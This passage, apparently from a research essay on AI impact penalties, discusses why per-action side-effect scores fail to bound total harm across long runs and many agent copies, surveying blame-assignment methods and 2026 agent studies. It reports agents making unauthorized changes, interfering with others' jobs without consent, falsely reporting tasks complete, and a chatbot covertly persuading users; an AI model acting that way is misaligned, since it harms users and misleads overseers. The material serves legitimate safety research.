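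Calculating J(N) in advance requires a joint model that predicts what all the copies will do and how their effects combine. If every copy runs this model, the fleet repeats the same calculation 100 times, and near the threshold, small differences between the copies' predictions could lead them to different decisions. A central program would only have to run the calculation once.

The copies also need a shared account that updates before each approval. Suppose the account shows 48 catches, and the other 52 copies check it at the same moment. Each calculates that one more catch would bring the total to 49, which is safe. They all go fishing, and the total reaches 100. To prevent this, each copy has to reserve its catch in the account before the next copy checks the total, which again puts the copies in an order.

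A fleet-wide inaction baseline also makes offsetting possible again, because one copy could lower the measured total by breaking a vase that another has rescued. Ordered step penalties avoid this, as the stepwise baseline does for a single agent.

Copies that follow the same policy and have the same information will all make the same choice if the policy doesn't involve chance, so either all 100 fish or none do. A copy that takes the other 99 catches as given is considering an outcome that can't happen, in which it stays home and the others fish. If designers penalize the policy instead of the single action, the penalty for the collapse is J(N) − J(∅) = 100 instead of zero.

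But if no copy fishes, the fleet gives up 49 safe catches. A random policy can recover some of them. If each copy independently fishes with probability 0.38, the fleet makes 38 catches on average, and the chance of a collapse is about 1%. If the copies are numbered, the policy can tell copies 1 to 49 to fish and the rest not to, which allows all 49 catches with no risk. In practice, copies see different conversations and files, so their choices will be similar but not identical, and designers would have to estimate how similar.

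Turner considers a related case in *Towards a New Impact Measure*. *Acausal cooperation* means that agents cooperate without communicating, because each expects the others to reason as it does. Turner argues that AUP agents don't seem inclined to cooperate this way if doing so would increase impact, because an agent that expects its cooperation to raise impact, compared with doing nothing, incurs the same penalty as if it had caused the impact itself. Turner also expects no cooperation with agents outside the epoch. This matters for a plan to start with a very small impact budget and raise it slowly, because an unsafe agent with a small budget would then have no reason to hold back for the benefit of later versions with larger budgets.

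The argument is plausible for deliberate cooperation. It assumes the agent counts the other agents' matching choices as consequences of its own, so its penalty includes the joint effect. But the copies in the fishing example don't need to cooperate. Each fishes for its own reward and takes the others' catches as given, so its AUP penalty for the collapse is zero. Turner has also said a good measure would keep the joint impact of several agents within the sum of their budgets. AUP doesn't guarantee this unless someone specifies what the other agents do in the comparison.

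### Splitting a joint penalty by blame

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, listed side effects among several agents as an open question. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, developed a method for teams whose members cause little or no harm alone. Their example is a warehouse where one robot can carry a large shelf through a narrow corridor without trouble, but several robots at once block the way for people. The method, called RECON, has four steps:

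1. Each robot works out the best policy for its own task, ignoring the others.
2. A central monitor calculates the joint penalty for what the robots would do together.
3. If the penalty exceeds a tolerance, a second central program divides it among the robots.
4. Each robot plans again, putting its task first and its share of the penalty second.

The division depends on how much each robot could have lowered the joint penalty by changing its own part of the situation. If R is the joint penalty, R* the largest possible joint penalty, mᵢ the lowest that robot i could have brought about and ε a small constant, then robot i's share is

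$$B_i=\frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}\,R,\qquad b_i=\tfrac12\big(R^{*}+\varepsilon+R-m_i\big)$$

The shares add up to R. When the program looks for mᵢ, it changes only features that affect the side effect, such as the size of the shelf a robot is carrying. Rustagi and Saisubramanian argue that moving a robot elsewhere would reveal little about the effect of several robots carrying large shelves.

The term R* keeps the shares defined when no robot could have made a difference alone. It also keeps them fairly even, because R − mᵢ lies between 0 and R*, so no robot's share can be more than about twice another's. Suppose R and R* are both 10, and one robot could have prevented the whole penalty while the other could have prevented none of it. The first gets a penalty of 6.67 and the second gets 3.33. If 60 of 100 copies overfish the stock and no single copy could have prevented the collapse, each of the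 100 gets a penalty of 1, including the 40 that stayed idle.

Each robot's share of the joint penalty becomes a penalty on its own local state, such as carrying a large shelf in a corridor. This lets each robot plan separately, but a penalty on one robot's state can't depend on what the others are doing, so the individual penalties may add up to the joint penalty in some situations but not in all.

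Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in simulations of the warehouse, of underwater robots that could damage coral by carrying chemical samples past it in groups, and of a kitchen where cooks had to keep food away from garbage bins. They first varied the share of robots that replanned from 10% to 100% in teams of 25, starting with those that had the most blame. RECON reduced the joint penalty without changing most robots' policies. They then varied the team size while half the robots replanned, and RECON left a lower penalty than the other methods they tried. With 100 robots, the calculation took about 4 minutes in the underwater setting, 12 in the warehouse and 205 in the kitchen.

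They also ran two real robots on a map where it was impossible to avoid every side effect. The table shows how often the robots were in a state with a side effect:

| Method | States with a side effect |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 40.3% |
| Last-to-join charge | 38.9% |
| Each robot considers the others' interests | 46.8% |
| RECON, extended to unseen states | 10.3% |

The last-to-join penalty, which researchers call the *difference reward*, barely improved on having no penalty. This result comes from only one map with two robots, so it is weak evidence about large teams.

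The simulated penalties grew with the logarithm of the number of robots involved, on the reasoning that an eleventh robot in a corridor makes little difference. With the formula's constants set to 1, ten robots incur a total penalty of ln 11 = 2.4. Penalizing each robot as if it were alone would give a total of 6.9, and penalizing each as if it were the last to join would give 0.95. Each additional robot adds less than the one before, so the tests didn't include a sudden threshold like the fish stock's. Rustagi and Saisubramanian also assume that side effects are undesirable but not catastrophic, and put every robot's task first, so some side effects can remain even if all the robots replan.

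*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, a 2025 paper from the robotics conference ICRA, uses a central monitor. The monitor needs its designers or human feedback to specify which combinations of actions do harm and how much. It also has to observe every robot's part of the situation. An operator who runs all the copies on one system may be able to provide this information, but copies that work for different companies would have to reveal their plans to a common monitor.

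In *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination*, Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues instead let neighboring robots choose their actions together. The researchers assume that each side effect involves a small group, such as robots in adjacent rooms that make too much noise if they push boxes at the same time. One member of each group stores the values of the group's joint actions, and the robots exchange messages to find the best combination. In simulations with five or six robots, this worked better than methods without coordination. No central program has to choose the robots' actions, but the robots still learn the penalties from a simulator trained on human feedback. The method would be hard to use for the fish stock, where all 100 copies belong to one group and have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of fishing and staying home.

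More recent work focuses on teams of language-model agents. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) directly penalizes favors between agents that harm an absent team. In one test, this reduced the harmful share from 43.9% to 24.1%, partly because the agents did fewer favors. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) keeps a team's score between 0 and 1, so there is a fixed amount of credit to divide. But *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that some outcomes have no single point of failure, which makes it hard to assign responsibility from a record of each agent's actions.

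*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a real case like the reservoir example. Three agents contributed to a medical answer that lost 9 points because it did not clearly oppose an unproven treatment. Any group of these agents, or any one of them alone, would have incurred the same penalty. Each agent's last-to-join charge is therefore zero, while its Shapley share is 3 points. An automated method for identifying the responsible groups found only those that included agent B, so it would assign all 9 points to B.

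## Measuring the total in agents that are running

Operators can test whether per-action scores add up by running agents, measuring how much the world then differs from how it would have been without them, and comparing this difference with the sum of the scores. Several 2026 studies carry out parts of this test on language-model agents.

### A procedure

Suppose an operator wants to test an agent that tidies a company's file server. Each action's score is the number of files it changes outside the agent's task.

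1. Make two identical copies of the server, including its scheduled jobs. Run the agent on one and leave the other alone.
2. Score each action as it happens, and add up the scores.
3. At a fixed time, count the files that differ between the two copies, again leaving out changes that the task required.
4. Repeat the test with runs ten and a hundred times as long, and then with 10 and 100 copies of the agent.

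The operator should also compare two servers that no agent has touched. If they differ by three files, a difference of three after an agent's run is not evidence that the agent changed anything. Another check is to delete ten files by hand and see whether the count rises by ten. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) needed such a check in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, because their snapshots of a shopping application skipped large database tables and so missed every change to a customer's cart.

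The timing of the comparison also matters. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a coding agent that set up a database costing $375 a month for a small development project. The developer noticed six months later, when a $2,400 bill arrived for something that should have cost about $30. A comparison at the end of the agent's session would have shown one extra database and almost no cost.

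Suppose the scores average 0.05 per action, so that they sum to 5, 50 and 500 in runs of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 actions. The measured totals could then follow any of these patterns:

| Total after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 actions | The sum is | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 50, 500 | about right | the effects are separate |
| 5, 20, 25 | too high | actions undo each other, or the measure is near its maximum |
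| 5, 500, 50,000 | too low | effects keep growing after the action, or combine |

The shortest run gives the same result in all three cases, so a test of 100 actions can't distinguish them. If the sum is too high, a cap on it still protects the server but stops the agent earlier than necessary, while a sum that is too low makes the cap fail to protect the server. The sum can also look about right by coincidence, for instance if the scores leave out ten deleted files but include ten moves that the agent later reversed. Comparing the lists of changed files would reveal these errors.

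To test for combined effects, the operator can run 100 copies of an agent together on one server and another 100 each on its own server. If the shared server changes more than all the separate servers combined, the copies are together causing harm that none of them causes alone.

If the total is far above the sum, replays can help locate the cause. The operator repeats the run, stops the agent partway and lets the server continue to the same end time. Suppose the server crashes after a run of 1,000 actions but not when the agent is absent. Ten replays are then enough to find an action where the server crashes if the agent stops just after it but not if the agent stops just before it, because each replay halves the number of actions left to search. This works only if the operator can reproduce the run exactly.

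### AUP in SafeLife

After the short gridworld tests, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a set of larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. In that game, each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbors are alive, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns, and nothing in the reward protects the green cells.

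The side-effect score measures total impact. It compares the green cells at the end of an episode with those in the same world left alone for the same number of steps. Disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4 to the score.

The penalty used a single auxiliary reward. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue that reward. Finally, it learned its task with the penalty, which took another 3.9 million steps in most tasks. The table compares this agent with one trained by the same method without a penalty.

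| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 28% | higher |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

In the third task, episodes lasted about 780 steps with the penalty and 472 without it. The penalized agent's side effects per step were about 38% of the unpenalized agent's, but it had more steps in which to cause them, so the rate per step overstates how much the penalty reduced the total.

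Unlike the gridworld experiments, these results show that AUP can reduce total impact over hundreds of steps. They don't show that the summed penalties bound that impact. The penalties are measured in units of auxiliary reward and the side-effect score counts displaced cells, so neither is guaranteed to be larger. Turner and colleagues were surprised by their results with four and eight auxiliary rewards, since using more rewards had reduced side effects in the gridworlds. When they raised the penalty's coefficient far enough, the agent stopped moving.

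None of the 2026 studies described here computed relative reachability or AUP penalties. Overman and Bayati came closest, but they replaced AUP's Q-values with other scores. One reason for the gap, according to *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), is that these measures need states that designers can observe, which limits them to fairly simple environments. The 2026 studies can therefore show how totals grow and which harms a check on single actions would miss, but not whether a sum of AUP penalties would have been high enough.

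Another obstacle is the amount of computation required. To score one action, an agent would have to pursue every auxiliary goal twice, once after the action and once after a no-op. With 30 goals and 10,000 actions, that takes 600,000 extra runs. Scoring 100 randomly chosen actions and multiplying the sum of their scores by 100 would take 6,000 runs. This estimate is right on average, but if a single action does nearly all the damage, the sample will miss it 99% of the time.

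### Twenty edits to one document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how damage grows with the length of a run. The researchers gave language models real documents from 52 professional fields, such as accounting ledgers, recipes and music notation. Each task was a pair of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting a ledger into one file per type of expense and then merging the files again. A perfect model would return the original document, so any difference is a side effect. The original also serves as the run without an agent, since an unedited document stays the same.

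They scored similarity to the original from 0 to 100 after each pair of edits. If every pair did as much new damage as the first, ten pairs would do ten times as much:

| Model | Points lost after one pair | Ten times that | Points lost after ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 | 32 | 19.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8 | 58 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 | 57 | 28.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 8.9 | 89 | 35.9 |
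| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 85 | 51.7 |

Adding up the individual losses overstates the total damage for all five models, partly because a model can't lose the same line of a ledger twice. But that doesn't explain the whole difference. If GPT-5.4 had lost 5.7% of whatever was left each time, it would have lost 44 points by the end, more than it actually did. Most documents had fewer than ten tasks, so some tasks were repeated, and a model may do less new damage when it repeats an edit.

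The overstatement varies between models, so the result of a short test can't simply be scaled down. GPT-5 did slightly less damage than Kimi K2.5 after one pair of edits and far more after ten. Newer models probably do less damage, but an operator would still need to test them on long runs.

### Permitted calls that do harm when repeated

Agents that use online services can do harm with calls that are individually allowed. To detect this, an evaluator needs to know which changes the user authorized. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces a benchmark that lists the permitted changes for each of 201 office tasks, then replays the agent's actions to find any other changes. Across 11 models, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorized change, such as canceling a whole series of meetings instead of one. Among runs that met the user's goal, the share was 12.8%. It fell to 4.1% after excluding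 ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first.

Even an authorized call can do harm if the agent repeats it. A call is *idempotent* if repeating it has no further effect. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, but turning it up by one degree is not. Charging a customer's card isn't idempotent either, unless the service accepts an *idempotency key*, a label that the agent attaches to the request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the first result instead of charging the card again.

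Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. In 25,930 episodes, Li deliberately caused faults and then counted the completed effects in a ledger. These are the results for the six strongest models when a fault occurred:

| Fault | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The request succeeded, but the confirmation was lost | 0.5% |
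| The request was still on its way when the agent gave up waiting | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

If a confirmation is lost, the agent can check whether the charge went through. But if the request is still on its way, the agent finds no charge and sends another request, and then both arrive. A per-action penalty wouldn't prevent the second charge either, because the agent's model of the world contains no charge yet, so the penalty is the same as for a single, requested charge. The bound on the total assumed that this model was right, and the agent can't detect that it is wrong here. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

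Li also made every service accept idempotency keys. Without further instruction, agents attached a key in 98% of episodes, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Waiting longer before trying again worked less well. When delays varied widely, waits of up to an hour avoided duplicates in 84% of episodes and took about 50 minutes each. Keys that software attached automatically avoided duplicates in 94% of episodes and took a minute and a half.

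The percentages apply only after a fault, so they don't measure how often duplicates occur in ordinary use. If an agent made 10,000 requests and gave up on one in every 1,000 while it was still in transit, the agent would have about ten faults and cause five or six duplicates.

Trofimov and Novikov studied failures that arose without anyone causing them in recorded runs of AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and shopping apps in which agents write short programs to do their tasks. A program might add an item to a cart, save an address and then crash. The first two changes remain, but the agent sees only an error, rewrites the program and runs it again. The agent did something harmful in 30 of the 143 such cases with a clear outcome. After weighting for how they drew the sample, the researchers estimated a rate of 24.6%, with an interval from about 16% to 34%. Most of the 200 sampled runs used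 older models, and only 9 used models from 2026.

Twenty of the 30 harmful recoveries repeated an effect. Four deleted something that was already there, and six made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. A monitor that looks for repeated calls found 75% of the repeated effects in the wider sample but only 41% of all the harm.

Idempotency keys helped less here because the agent had written a new program. In a small pilot with one model, the agent gave the same operation a new key each time, and harm did not detectably fall. A system could instead suppress any call whose contents match an earlier one. In the recorded runs, this would have blocked every harmful call in 14 to 18 of the 30 recoveries, but it would also have blocked calls that the task required in 30 episodes, for example when an agent emptied a cart and had to add the same product again.

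### Several agents

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tests whether individual behavior determines the group's total. Groups of nine agents chose between services, and each agent's prompt contained a number. In one condition, all nine agents in a group saw the same number, and in the other they saw different numbers. Both conditions used the same 216 prompts, grouped differently. In two of the models tested, the agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions, yet the groups' results differed markedly.

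Suppose nine agents each pick service A half the time. If they all use the same random number to choose, A gets either nine requests or none. If they use different numbers, it most often gets four or five. The average is 4.5 either way, so scores for single agents would be identical. But a service that can handle only five requests fails about half the time when the agents share a number and about a quarter of the time when they don't.

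*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served everyone with teams in which each person had their own agent. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible value, a team that could exchange messages achieved 30%, and a team without messaging achieved 7%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. The scenarios differed between team sizes, so the decline may not be due to size alone.

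GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario. A measure of the group's output would therefore count the interference as an improvement, although the affected researchers would call it a side effect.

Using separate agents did not always make results worse. In a simulated clinic where agents booked urgent appointments, teams without direct messages often did as well as teams with them, because all the agents could read the same patient notes. Paliskara and colleagues found that, with Opus 5, stricter booking instructions raised the success rate of teams with messages from about 70% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%.

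In software teams, harm can arise because no agent checks the finished product. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers. Each was asked to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, which was impossible on the data provided. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's, which means they missed about 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients with sepsis in the test data. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

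Each programmer had completed an assigned part, but teams tested the whole program less often and were less likely to fix the problems they found. In a statistical analysis, differences in testing, finding and fixing problems accounted for 84% of the gap. For a second program, which recommended news articles, these differences explained much less of the gap, and the gap with Mythos Preview was only 3 points. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document and put one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety.

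Both studies measure how well a task turned out, and both compare a team with one agent, so they show what changes with the number of agents rather than the total relative to no agents. The sepsis result still matters for scoring, because a reviewer who examined the eight parts separately could approve all of them. Srinivasan and colleagues added reviewers for each part, including some told to think about safety, but this did not reliably close the gap.

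### Small effects on many people

Operators can estimate how an agent changes people's views by comparing randomly chosen groups, since they can't see what the same person would have thought without the agent. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared such groups among 3,160 people who used a chatbot for everyday tasks. For some, whenever the subject fitted the conversation, the chatbot quietly argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of this second group had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

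Eight weeks of covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a specific payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point with the covert arguments and 21 with the open conversation.

When arguing covertly, the chatbot raised the subject in an average of 1.8 to 3 conversations per person, depending on which side it argued, and typically used 54 words each time. The open conversation contained 212 words on the subject. If persuasion grew in proportion to the number of words, the covert arguments should have moved opinion by roughly 0.17 to 0.28 standard deviations, at least five times what the researchers measured.

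The effect did not grow with time or exposure either. Weekly surveys showed no upward trend, and people whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard more of the arguments but were no more persuaded. Some of the effect may have faded. The shift was 0.099 among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, compared with 0.059 among those who had one within a week. People were not randomly assigned to these groups, so the difference only hints at fading. If influence does fade, adding up the separate effects overstates the total.

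The experiment provides less evidence about thousands of small pushes, because few people received even a handful and four in ten never encountered the arguments. The chatbot also affected more than the target opinion, since people who received the covert arguments were 0.11 standard deviations less willing to keep using it.

Even an average shift of one percentage point among 100 million voters would change a million votes. If the chatbot reached only three voters in ten and had the same effect on them, it would change 300,000 votes, enough to raise support in a referendum from 49.9% to 50.2%. That estimate is probably too high for a campaign that argues for one side, since many users would already agree with it. But an election has a threshold, like the fish stock, so a change that hardly matters in most years can decide a close result. Velez and colleagues note that effects of this size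 could matter in a close election.

The interval around the estimated shift of 1 point ran from −1.6 to 3.7, so the covert arguments may not have changed any votes. An experiment with the same design would need about 37,000 people in this comparison, instead of 2,566, to detect a true shift of 1 point four times out of five.
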